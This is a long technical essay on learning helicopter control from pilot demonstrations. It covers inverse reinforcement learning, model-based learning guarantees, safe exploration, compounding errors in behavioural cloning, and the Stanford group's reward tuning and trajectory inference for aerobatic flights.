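The guarantee depends mainly on the list of features being complete. If the true reward includes something the list leaves out, the possible loss grows with the size of the omission. For example, if the pilot also cares about strain on the rotor, policy C could match both features and still wear out the machine.

The learner must also be able to do what the expert does. A pilot who listens to the rotor reacts to something the helicopter's twelve state numbers do not include. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies such cases, where no policy available to the learner matches the expert. A learner may then closely match each of the expert's actions and still be unable to finish the manoeuvre. The sensible standard is the best policy the learner can carry out, but nobody knows in advance which policy that is.

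Even when both premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy will perform about as well as the expert. If a pilot drifts during every somersault, a policy with the same feature expectations can drift too.

### Reward ambiguity and wrong models of the expert

Recovering the reward itself is much harder than matching performance. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a policy that is known to be optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If the expert takes action $a_1$ in state $s$, then for every other action $a$,

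$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the total reward that the expert can expect from state $s'$ onwards. In words, the expert's action must lead to states at least as good, on average, as any alternative would. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because then every state is equally good. So does any consistent reward after multiplication by a positive number. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further criterion. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a useful reward should also separate the wanted policy clearly from unwanted ones.

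Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between using an inferred reward to imitate someone and using it to find out what that person wants. An imitator can use any reward that produces the right behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding the potential-based bonus that Ng used in the 2003 flights, does not change how policies rank.

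Problems arise when two rewards have the same best policy in the demonstrated conditions but different ones elsewhere. For example, a pilot hovering a perfectly balanced helicopter in still air would barely move the sticks. The recording would fit both a reward for staying in place and a reward for keeping the sticks still. When a gust hits, the best policy is to correct the helicopter's position if the reward is for staying in place, but to do nothing if it is for keeping the sticks still.

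In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They show how much easier the problem becomes if the expert acts with some randomness, taking better actions more often but not always. How often the expert takes each lesser action then indicates how much worse the expert considers it. Demonstrations in several environments narrow the possible rewards further.

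This solution needs an accurate model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. With two options and $\beta = 1$, an expert who picks the better one 99% of the time must value it $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ points more. At 99.9% the gap is 6.9 points, so a change of 0.9 percentage points in behaviour raises the inferred difference by about half.

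Getting $\beta$ wrong by the same factor everywhere is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But if a pilot concentrates twice as hard when upside down, a program that assumes a constant $\beta$ will infer that precision matters twice as much there.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed such errors for finite sets of states and actions and concluded that a very mild mistake in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The problem is no smaller for continuous actions such as stick positions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result that arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

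*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring theorem. If a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward carries over to other environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because they allow a small change in behaviour, which may correspond to a very different reward, while the 2026 theorem assumes that the rewards are close. The theorem also excludes experts who always act in the same way, because identifying the reward requires some randomness in their behaviour.

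The 2004 theorem still holds despite this, because it uses the expert's feature counts and doesn't depend on a theory of how the expert chooses actions. But this limits how far anyone can claim that a program has discovered what a pilot wanted.

### Learning the dynamics without exploration policies

The 2005 theorem was a response to algorithms such as E3, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. E3 first runs exploration policies, which visit states and actions that its model predicts badly, and switches to an exploitation policy, which is chosen for high reward, only when the model is accurate enough. E3 is proven to reach near-optimal performance after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. On a helicopter, however, the badly modelled states include those that lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng considered the method impractical for many real machines, and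 their own first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the helicopter's limits by hand.

They replaced exploration with a demonstration and a loop:

1. A teacher performs the task several times. The computer records the flights and their average score.
2. The program fits a dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. It computes a policy that is nearly the best possible in that model.
4. The policy flies the real machine several times.
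5. If its average score is close enough to the teacher's, the process ends. Otherwise the new flights join the data, and the program returns to step 2.

Every policy in this loop is meant to perform the task well. Engineers often work in a similar way, adjusting a simulator after a controller succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. The theorem gives conditions under which this process must eventually work.

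The proof rests on the Simulation Lemma, which relates errors in a model's predictions to errors in its estimate of a policy's total score. Suppose that for a certain set of state–action pairs, the predicted probabilities of the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$. (The measure is variational distance, the largest disagreement about the probability of any event.) Suppose also that the policy stays within this set for the whole flight with probability at least $1-\eta$. If a flight lasts $H$ steps and each step earns at most $R_{\max}$, the real and simulated scores differ by at most

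$$H^2\varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

The first term contains $H^2$ because a wrong prediction can occur at any of $H$ steps and affect all the steps after it. The second term accounts for flights that leave the well-modelled set, where the estimate can be wrong by the whole score. With $H = 100$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, each term is 0.1, so the model's estimate is off by at most 0.2 out of about 100.

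At fifty decisions a second, though, 100 steps take two seconds. A 35-second flight has 1,750 steps, and with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ the bound rises to about 32 out of 1,750. As a share of the possible score, that is about nine times the bound for 100 steps.

An example with scores out of 100 shows why the loop must end. Suppose the teacher scores 80. The teacher's flights provide plenty of data, so the teacher's policy also scores about 80 in the model. The best policy in the model must score at least as well there, say 85. In real flight, that policy scores 50, so the model's estimate was 35 points too high. By the lemma, this can happen only if the new policy often reaches states and actions that the model predicts badly. The failed flights provide data on those states and actions, which improves the next model. The program can reach badly modelled states and actions only a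 limited number of times before it has modelled them well.

The harder part is to show that the model stays accurate for the teacher's flights as extra data are added. Later flights depend on earlier results, so they are not independent samples. For dynamics that are linear in their unknown parameters, Abbeel and Ng handle this by letting an adversary choose the later data. The true parameters predict the teacher's flights better than any inaccurate set does, by a margin that grows with the number of those flights, and the chance that later data ever cancel this margin is exponentially small. The proof needs only a first model that is accurate for one good policy, so poor demonstrations can be enough if they cover the states that policy visits.

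The guarantee's bounds on demonstrations and rounds of testing are polynomial but enormous. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions and 100 steps, scoring within 10 points of the teacher with 95% confidence requires about 1.9 quadrillion demonstrations under the paper's explicit formulas, which also allow up to about 890 trillion rounds of testing. These are worst-case figures that no one would use to plan an experiment. The theorem's contribution is the principle that a learner given a demonstration can do without exploration policies.

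The theorem also limits how many tests can fail, but not the damage from any one of them. It assumes that rewards are never negative, so the worst possible flight scores zero, and that each trial starts afresh with an intact helicopter, whereas a single crash can end a real project. Abbeel and Ng base their case for safety on experience: of the many dozens of exploitation policies they had flown, none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the exploring pilot did. This is good evidence that such policies are gentler than deliberate exploration. But a policy can also crash because it relies on an inaccurate model, and searching for a high score makes this more likely. Where data are scarce, the model may wrongly predict that flying is easy, and the search will then favour policies that steer the helicopter into those states.

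### When every available model is wrong

The 2005 proof assumes that the true dynamics belong to the class of models that the program can fit. The Stanford models left out the air that the rotor stirs up, so no setting of their parameters could match the true dynamics exactly. The proof therefore doesn't apply to them. Fitting the newest flights better may then require fitting the teacher's flights worse.

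According to Stanford University's page on the research, a 2006 algorithm by Abbeel, Quigley and Ng measured a policy's performance in real trials and used a crude model only to find small changes to the policy. The Stanford group proved that this could give near-optimal performance with an approximate model, and demonstrated it on a radio-controlled car and in a flight simulator.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replied to the 2005 theorem more directly. They first asked what happens if a program fits a model once, to flights by an expert, and then optimises a policy in it. Let $c_\pi$ be the largest ratio between how often a policy $\pi$ visits any state–action pair and how often the training data contain it. Compared with the expert's policy, and leaving aside errors in the optimisation, the extra cost of the learned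 policy $\hat\pi$ is at most

$$\frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_E}{2}\,K\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the training data, $c_E$ is the ratio for the expert, and $K$ depends on the range of costs and the discount factor. The dangerous quantity is $c_{\hat\pi}$. If the learned policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that made up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 100. A model that looks excellent on average can then be useless where the policy actually flies. Nobody can check $c_{\hat\pi}$ beforehand, because the policy does not exist until the program has fitted the model.

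Their remedy changes the 2005 loop in one important respect. In every round, half of the new data come from the current policy and half from the expert, or from some other source that covers the states a good policy would visit. The bound becomes

$$c_E\,K\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big)$$

and $c_{\hat\pi}$ has disappeared. Here $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the error of the best available model on all the data collected, and $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ shrinks as the rounds go on. The process therefore either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the data, in which case the engineers need a better class.

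The even split matters because in the 2005 loop the expert flies only at the start. If the expert supplies the first 100 records and test flights add 100 in each of 49 further rounds, the expert's share of the data falls to 2%. A wrong model can then fit the expert's flights poorly with almost no effect on its overall fit.

Ross and Bagnell compared the two methods on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, repeating each experiment 20 times. One task was to hover in strong noise, with and without a control delay that the linear models could not represent. The other was to fly a funnel of four full circles with the nose pointing inwards. In both tasks, the 2005 method improved on its first policy and then levelled off. The balanced method kept improving, and in the hover task it eventually beat the expert, a computer controller derived from a linear approximation of the true dynamics.

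These results support the diagnosis about neglected expert data, but they don't show that the balanced method is safe to use on a real helicopter. During hover training, the simulator stopped any flight that strayed too far from the target. In real flights, someone would have had to rescue the helicopter each time.

### Safe exploration as the ability to return

In the same year, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed a definition of safety that a learning program could use as a constraint, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They trace the danger of algorithms like E3 to an assumption that authors usually treat as a technicality. The proofs assume ergodicity, which means that some policy can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for helicopters, because a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it started.

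Their definition asks whether the machine could still get home. Suppose that an exploration policy starts from a home state $s_0$ and that someone calls the machine back at time $T$, perhaps because fuel is low. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\Pr(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T)\big] \;\ge\; \delta$$

The expectation covers both chance events in flight and the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics. A novice pilot follows a similar rule by hopping a few centimetres off the ground and trying each control while still low enough to shut down the engine and land.

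Forbidding certain states or actions can't express the same idea, because risk accumulates with repetition. An action with a 10% risk of disaster meets a safety level of 80% if the machine takes it once, but after ten repetitions the chance of survival is only 35%, even though the state and action are the same each time. The machine also needs a single return policy that works across plausible models. Having a way back under each model isn't enough if it lies to the left under one and to the right under another.

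Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the chance of return and require the bound to exceed $\delta$. This keeps the guarantee but rules out some safe policies. In one of their grid worlds, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two. They demonstrated the method on grid worlds and a map of Martian terrain, which are far simpler problems than flight.

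The definition adds a limit on the chance of irreversible harm, which the 2005 theorem lacks. However, it depends on the prior belief about the dynamics. If that prior is confident but wrong about how a helicopter behaves near the ground, the estimated probability of returning will also be wrong. The choice of $\delta$ matters too. A machine with an independent 99% chance of returning from each outing has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 outings.

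### How copying errors compound

Behavioural cloning avoids these questions about rewards and models, but its errors can build up, as Pomerleau saw when he trained his van to steer. If a policy makes a mistake with probability $p$ at each of $T$ steps, and one mistake can spoil all the steps that follow, the expected number of spoiled steps is about $pT^2/2$. An error rate of one mistake per 10,000 steps would spoil roughly 150 of the 1,750 steps in a 35-second flight. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) traces this quadratic growth to a 2010 analysis by Ross and Bagnell.

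That analysis suits problems where the policy chooses from a short list of actions and can be exactly right most of the time. Stick positions are continuous, so a policy that imitates the pilot is almost always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that these errors can grow exponentially.

One of their simplified examples has a single error $x$ and an unknown sign:

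$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

The expert knows the sign and keeps $x$ at zero, so the demonstrations never show how the machine responds to an error. Near $x = 0$, a smooth policy behaves like $u = kx$. If the sign is plus, $k = -1.1$ cancels the error, but if the sign is minus, it multiplies the error by 2.2 at every step. With $k = 0$, the error grows by 10% a step either way. For every choice of $k$, the error grows by at least 10% a step on one of the two machines. At that rate, an error of one centimetre exceeds a metre after 50 steps, which take one second at fifty decisions a second.

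Their general theorems concern the ratio of error in flight to error on the expert's data. In some stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves, this ratio still grows at least as fast as $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps for every smooth policy with simple randomness, until the error reaches a ceiling. At 100 steps this is a factor of about 130. If the system may be unstable, as a helicopter is, the rate becomes $2^H$, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid this. That includes inverse reinforcement learning, unless the method can interact with the machine or has some information about its dynamics.

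These results concern the worst systems that the researchers could construct. The theorem for unstable systems covers flights of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{d/8}$ steps, where $d$ is the number of state variables. That is only two steps for the helicopter's 12 variables, and a flight of 100 steps would need 43 variables. The theorem therefore does not prove that a cloned helicopter controller must fail. However, the mechanism in the one-variable example does not depend on having many variables, and it could naturally arise in an unstable hover.

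Examples outside helicopter research suggest that the mechanism also matters in practice. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) describes a cloned controller that has an arbitrarily small error on the training data but still makes a plasma exponentially unstable, because the demonstrations never excited one of the plasma's unstable modes. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports measurements on learned policies that plan several actions at a time. States in which errors clearly died away were uncommon, and error growth was common where the measurements were conclusive.

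Cloning can still work very well. *Physical AI* notes that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not, and attributes failures partly to poor coverage of the relevant states. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning keeps the growth of errors modest, even in an unstable system, if the expert can stabilise the machine and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended path. Demonstrations in which a pilot corrects for gusts may therefore be more useful than perfect flights in still air.

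A learner can also avoid this problem if it knows the machine's dynamics, because it can then consider only policies that stabilise the machine. This supports the Stanford group's decision to fit a dynamics model to flights with abrupt stick movements, but only partly, because a fitted model is an estimate.

Researchers have also tried to improve cloning itself. The best-known method, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. On a helicopter, this requires letting a partly trained policy fly the aircraft. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

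Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved guarantees for two alternatives that do not require this. In action chunking, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions, which are all carried out before it receives the state again. This prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback. A helicopter alone is not, so action chunking would not help it, but it could if an inner autopilot steadied the helicopter.

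The second alternative suits unstable systems. A computer adds small random disturbances to the controls during some of the expert's demonstrations, but the recording keeps only the action the expert chose, so the data include examples of how the expert recovers. Some demonstrations must remain undisturbed because the disturbances also shift the path, and a policy trained only on shifted paths would learn the shift. The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics and an expert who reliably returns the machine to its intended path. For a helicopter, the method would avoid the risk of flying an unfinished policy but would introduce the risk of disturbing a pilot's controls.

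## The 2006 aerobatic flights and the choice of reward weights

The Stanford group's aerobatics project began without a good dynamics model or a good reward, so neither the 2004 nor the 2005 method was guaranteed to work for it. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues tried both methods on a real helicopter anyway (*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, 2006). Learning the dynamics went much as the theory suggested, but the inferred reward weights were often unsafe to fly, and the researchers ended up choosing the weights themselves.

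### Four manoeuvres from upright data

The helicopter was an XCell Tempest, a competition model about 1.4 metres long that weighed about six kilograms. It flew four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before: a flip, a roll and two types of funnel. In a flip, the helicopter turns forwards through 360 degrees while staying in roughly the same place, and in a roll it does the same sideways. A funnel is a steep sideways circle, flown with either the tail or the nose pointing at the centre.

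The helicopter falls while it is on its side. Once it is upside down, the controller reverses the thrust to push the helicopter back up and keeps it turning. The controller flew flips and rolls one after another, so it could not hover to correct the errors from one maneuver before starting the next.

The position sensors worked less well upside down, so the group collected all its modelling data in upright flight. The flips and rolls needed only five minutes of data, in which the pilot performed frequency sweeps, moving each control back and forth at varying speeds. The model could extrapolate to inverted flight because it treats gravity separately and assumes that the other forces, described relative to the helicopter's body, don't depend on which way up it is. Turning the helicopter over then changes only the direction of gravity relative to the body, which is known. The flips and rolls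 suggest that this assumption was accurate enough for these manoeuvres.

For the funnels, the group added recordings of the pilot flying funnels, but the first controllers still performed poorly and needed two further rounds of the 2005 procedure to improve. A likely reason is that a fast-moving rotor keeps entering air it has not already pushed downwards and so produces extra lift, an effect that sweeps near a hover would hardly show. Abbeel and colleagues report that they never needed more than three rounds, and they flew no exploration policies. The theorem's worst-case bounds are far too large to guarantee such a result, so the practical success owes more to a well-chosen model than to the proof.

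### Twenty-four weights

The reward had 24 features: the squared errors in position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, the squared control inputs, the squared changes in those inputs from one step to the next, and the squared running totals of past errors. The researchers chose these features and drew the target path by hand, but they still had to decide how much weight to give each feature.

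This choice mattered all the more because nobody could fly the target path exactly. It required the helicopter to turn over on the spot, but a helicopter on its side cannot hold its height. Some error was unavoidable, and the weights decided where it would go. As a simple illustration, suppose that the height error $h$ and the rotation error $q$ must add up to at least 1 in suitable units. Minimising $w_h h^2 + w_q q^2$ then gives

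$$h = \frac{w_q}{w_h + w_q}, \qquad q = \frac{w_h}{w_h + w_q}$$

Equal weights split the error evenly. If height counts nine times as much as rotation, the height error $h$ falls to 0.1 and the rotation error $q$ rises to 0.9, so the helicopter holds its height but hardly turns over. If the target were one the helicopter could fly, both errors could be zero whatever the weights. Abbeel and colleagues reported in a 2010 article that a fairly wide range of rewards worked once they inferred the path from the pilot's flights, and they gave the same explanation.

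The impossible target also kept the optimiser from converging for flips and rolls, because the first LQR controller strayed too far from the target path in simulation. The group therefore began with an artificial helicopter model that followed the path almost automatically. Its next state was $\alpha$ times the target state plus $1-\alpha$ times the state that the real model predicted. The group gradually lowered $\alpha$ from 0.999 to zero, recomputing the controller along the way.

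Blind search could not have found the weights. Only their ratios affect the best policy, but trying just three values for each of the 23 ratios would mean testing about 94 billion combinations. The group instead recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on it, but the intermediate weights it produced were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter".

Abbeel and colleagues don't report how many sets of weights were unsafe or what was wrong with them. One likely cause is that the 2004 theorem covers only the final blend of policies, not each policy along the way. Some of these intermediate policies come from absurd weights, like the ones that rewarded rough handling in the hovering example, and could destroy a real helicopter. If the dynamics model was wrong, a policy could also match the pilot's feature totals in simulation and still fly badly.

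The researchers still compared the controller with the pilot, but they chose the reward weights by hand. In each round, they looked for the features on which the two differed most, raised or lowered the weights on those features, and computed a new controller. They described this as following the philosophy of the algorithm but not its strict formulation. Even so, the process converged after a few rounds.

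The researchers adjusted the weights by hand in much the same direction as the algorithm, whose simpler version also puts more weight on whatever the learner does worse than the expert. But the algorithm recalculates every weight at once, whereas the researchers changed only those that stood out, which probably kept each new controller close to one they already understood. They gave up the theorem's guarantee, but it had not protected the helicopter from the intermediate policies.

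### The flip that oscillated only in reality

For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights by hand until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. On the real helicopter, the controller oscillated in a way the pilot's flips didn't, so the researchers raised the penalty on changes in the control inputs. This produced the final controller, and they used the same weights for the rolls.

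Without a penalty on changes in the inputs, the group's controllers had tended to switch rapidly between low and high values. The ordinary penalty on large inputs could not have distinguished this switching from steady inputs of the same size. For example, the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both have squares that add up to 4, but the squared changes between steps add up to 12 for the first sequence and zero for the second.

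*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) describes the same problem in policies trained by reinforcement learning, which become too sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Real sensors are noisy and real motors can't follow very fast commands, so a policy that scores well in simulation may shake a real robot.

A flip does need some fast changes, however, since the collective has to swing from positive to negative and back each time. Penalising every change worked for the funnels, but it would have held back the flips and rolls. The group therefore designed the controller in two phases. It first computed the sequence of inputs $\bar u_t$ that would be best if there were no noise. It then designed the controller that would actually fly, treating the deviation from that plan as the input and penalising only changes in the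 deviation:

$$v_t = u_t - \bar u_t, \qquad \text{penalty} \propto \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the plan moves the collective from 5 to −5, and the controller, correcting for a gust, moves it from 5.2 to −4.9. The full change is 10.1, which squared is about 102. The deviation from the plan changes from 0.2 to 0.1, a change of 0.1, which squared is 0.01. Penalizing the change in deviation instead of the full change removes the penalty for the planned swing and keeps the same penalty for rapid unplanned corrections.

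The group's decision to change the reward seems to conflict with a rule that Ng later taught using the Stanford helicopter as an example. In his lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng wrote that if a controller flies well in simulation but not in real life, the problem is in the simulator. By this rule, the group should have responded to the oscillating flip by improving its model. But its extensive attempts to add missing physics, such as the flapping of the rotor blades, had not made its simulations more accurate, whereas changing a weight was easier and fixed the problem.

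At least part of the final weight probably made up for a model that predicted the effects of rapid control movements poorly, so the weight doesn't measure how much the pilot cared about smooth control. With a better model, a smaller penalty might have produced equally smooth flips. Someone who read the 24 weights as the pilot's preferences would mistake a fault in the simulator for something the pilot wanted.

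Engineers still make this correction. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) describes nearly the same step as in 2006. For flights on real aircraft, the researchers raised the penalty on differences between successive actions and relaxed the terms for accurate tracking, so that the policy gained less reward in simulation from correcting small errors. Xie and colleagues call a penalty on changing actions the prevailing approach for transferring learned controllers to real legged robots, but say it needs manual tuning. They propose penalising the policy's sensitivity to the state directly. They used one weight for it in all their experiments, including a simulated backflip and hopping on a real four-legged robot, so this penalty may not need manual tuning.

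### Steady errors and the funnel

The running totals of past errors dealt with steady errors, such as those caused by a constant wind. Suppose the wind pushes with strength $b$ and the controller pushes back with $k$ times the error $e$. The two balance when $e = b/k$, so the helicopter settles a fixed distance from its target. A controller that also responds to the total of past errors pushes harder the longer the error lasts.

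The group kept such a total for orientation, with each error fading by 1% per step. A constant error $e$ builds up to a total of $99e$. If the controller responds to this total with gain $k_i$, the balance becomes

$$e = \frac{b}{k + 99\,k_i}$$

With $k = 1$ and $k_i = 0.05$, the remaining error is about a sixth of what it was.

Orientation needed this treatment because LQR's linear approximation of the dynamics depends heavily on which way the helicopter points. An orientation error makes the approximation worse, so the control inputs become less suitable and the error grows. Without the total for heading, the funnels had heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. The totals seemed to matter less for flips and rolls. Adding a total for position brought no benefit, and giving it more weight often made the controllers unstable.

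The steep pitch of a funnel follows from its speed and radius. The vertical part of the rotor's thrust $T$ has to support the helicopter's weight, and the horizontal part has to keep it on the circle:

$$T\cos\theta = mg, \qquad T\sin\theta = \frac{mv^2}{r}, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{v^2}{rg}$$

In the reported tail-in funnel, the helicopter flew at 5.3 metres per second around a circle of radius 5 metres. The pitch angle $\theta$ is then given by $\tan\theta = 28.1/49.1 \approx 0.57$, so it is about 30 degrees. The thrust has to be about 15% greater than in a hover. Each circuit takes about six seconds, and the helicopter also has to turn its nose through 360 degrees in that time.

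Over twelve circuits, the root-mean-square error was 1.5 metres in position, or 30% of the circle's radius, and 15 degrees in heading. At this speed, the helicopter travels 1.3 metres and turns 15 degrees in a quarter of a second, so arriving slightly late or early could account for much of both errors. The reward measured errors against a moving target, an approach Ng and his Berkeley colleagues had rejected in 2003 because the helicopter lagged behind the target. LQR avoids most of that lag by computing in advance the inputs needed to follow the path, but wind and modelling errors can still put the helicopter ahead or behind.

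Abbeel and colleagues state that expert pilots can keep up this accuracy for one or two circuits at most. They give no measurements of a pilot's funnels, so the comparison depends on their own knowledge of what pilots can do. In 2010, they still rated the funnels as expert-level but called the early flips and rolls novice-level, though reliable. The standard deviation of the helicopter's position during the early rolls was about 4.6 metres, twice that of the later rolls flown along inferred paths.

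### The pilot's recording and the engineers' judgement

In the conclusion of the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues credit apprenticeship learning algorithms with determining the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) goes further and gives helicopter control as an example of a reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning. This is too strong for the flips, because the researchers chose the features, the target path, the first set of weights and the correction. The pilot's flying showed them that a flip need not oscillate, but an engineer would probably have assumed that without any recordings.

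The demonstrations may have helped more with the other weights, because bad values for those caused less obvious faults than shaking. An engineer can compare each feature of a controller's flight with the pilot's recording and see, for example, whether the controller uses too much cyclic or lets the heading wander. How much this helped is unknown, because the group did not compare its controllers with any tuned without a recording. The flights are better evidence about the algorithm, since its inventors chose not to use the weights it produced even though they had good reason to.

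The difficulty remains. *RAPID* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to drones that navigate by camera, describes the method's use on drones as unexplored. One reason it gives is that a drone easily crashes if its actions are too imprecise.

Setting weights by hand is hard too. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier work in which people found it surprisingly hard to tune as few as four weights, even for very small problems. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fly simulated jets through loops and rolls recorded by test pilots. Their reward had eight terms, four of which penalised changes in the controls, and they chose a separate set of weights for each manoeuvre. They also found that if they tuned the learning algorithm's settings very thoroughly, different weights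 could produce equally capable policies. That tuning could take up to a week, so they mostly adjusted the weights instead.

People can also shape a reward by comparing flights instead of setting weights. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics matched people's judgements of which flight was better only 60.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In their method, an annotator compares pairs of simulated flights and a program learns a reward that predicts the annotator's choices. A policy trained on such a reward flew repeated loops on a real 220-gram drone. The annotator doesn't need to be able to fly the manoeuvre, and a bad reward can't wreck the aircraft while the flights are simulated.

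## Inferring the intended manoeuvre from several imperfect flights

The helicopter could not fly the target paths that the Stanford group drew by hand in 2006. To draw a better path, an engineer would have to specify the helicopter's position, orientation, speed and rotation at every moment of a flip, and make them all consistent with the forces on the aircraft. That takes an accurate dynamics model of aerobatic flight, which the group did not have. A pilot's recorded flight is physically possible, because a helicopter actually flew it. But it contains the pilot's mistakes, and a controller that follows it perfectly will repeat them.

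Coates, Abbeel and Ng proposed reconstructing the flight a pilot was attempting from several flawed ones in a short workshop abstract, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*. Pilots tend to make different mistakes on different attempts, so the flights together may contain enough information to recover the intended one. They set out the algorithm and its first results in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), and Abbeel and colleagues gave the fullest account in their 2010 article. The reconstructed flight, or intended trajectory, replaced the hand-drawn path as the target for the LQR controller.

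### Why averaging fails

The simplest way to combine several attempts is to average them moment by moment. Suppose that a pilot twice hops four metres into the air and comes back down, but starts two seconds later the second time:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, first attempt (m) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Height, second attempt (m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
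| Average (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a simple example, a pilot flies the same hop twice, climbing steadily to four metres in two seconds and descending in another two, but the hop starts two seconds later in the second record. Averaging the two records gives a two-metre hop with a two-second pause at the top that neither attempt contains. Shifting the second record two seconds earlier lines up the attempts, and their average is then the four-metre hop. Real attempts are harder to line up because the pilot flies some parts of a manoeuvre faster and other parts slower each time.

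Averaging can fail even when the attempts are correctly aligned in time. Suppose that at the same point of a manoeuvre the helicopter is level in one attempt and tilted by 60 degrees in the other, and that the rotor's thrust equals the helicopter's weight in both. The sideways acceleration is zero in the first attempt and 0.87 times gravity in the second, so the average is 0.43 times gravity. But at the average tilt of 30 degrees, the same thrust would accelerate the helicopter sideways at 0.5 times gravity. The averaged record therefore describes a physically impossible flight, which a controller would again be unable to follow.

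### A hidden path and its imperfect copies

The Stanford method treats the intended trajectory as a hidden quantity and each demonstration as a distorted measurement of it. Let $z_t$ be the helicopter's state and control inputs at moment $t$ of the intended trajectory, and let $y^k_j$ be the state and inputs recorded at moment $j$ of the pilot's attempt number $k$. The model links them by

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

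The index $\tau^k_j$ is the point of the intended trajectory that the pilot had reached at moment $j$ of attempt $k$. The hidden trajectory has twice as many time steps as the average demonstration, and $\tau$ goes up by one, two or three at each recorded step, with two being the normal pace. The model therefore allows the pilot to fly any stretch at between half and one and a half times the normal pace, but never to return to an earlier point of the trajectory.

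The term $\delta^k_j$ is drift, such as a pilot's slow slide to one side during flips on the spot. Random noise that is independent from one reading to the next can't explain an error that lasts for hundreds of readings, so the model lets each attempt have an offset that changes slowly:

$$\delta^k_{t+1} = \delta^k_t + \text{small noise}$$

In the flights, the group allowed only position to drift in this way.

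The intended trajectory must also be one that the helicopter can fly, at least roughly:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + b_t + \text{noise}, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \text{small noise}$$

Here $f$ is the general dynamics model, fitted to flights that need not include the manoeuvre. This model could be badly wrong in aerobatics, where Abbeel and colleagues saw errors of up to three times gravity in its predictions of vertical acceleration. The correction $b_t$ absorbs errors that recur at the same point of every attempt. Each recording provides direct evidence about $b_t$, because a program can compare what $f$ predicted for the next moment with what the helicopter did.

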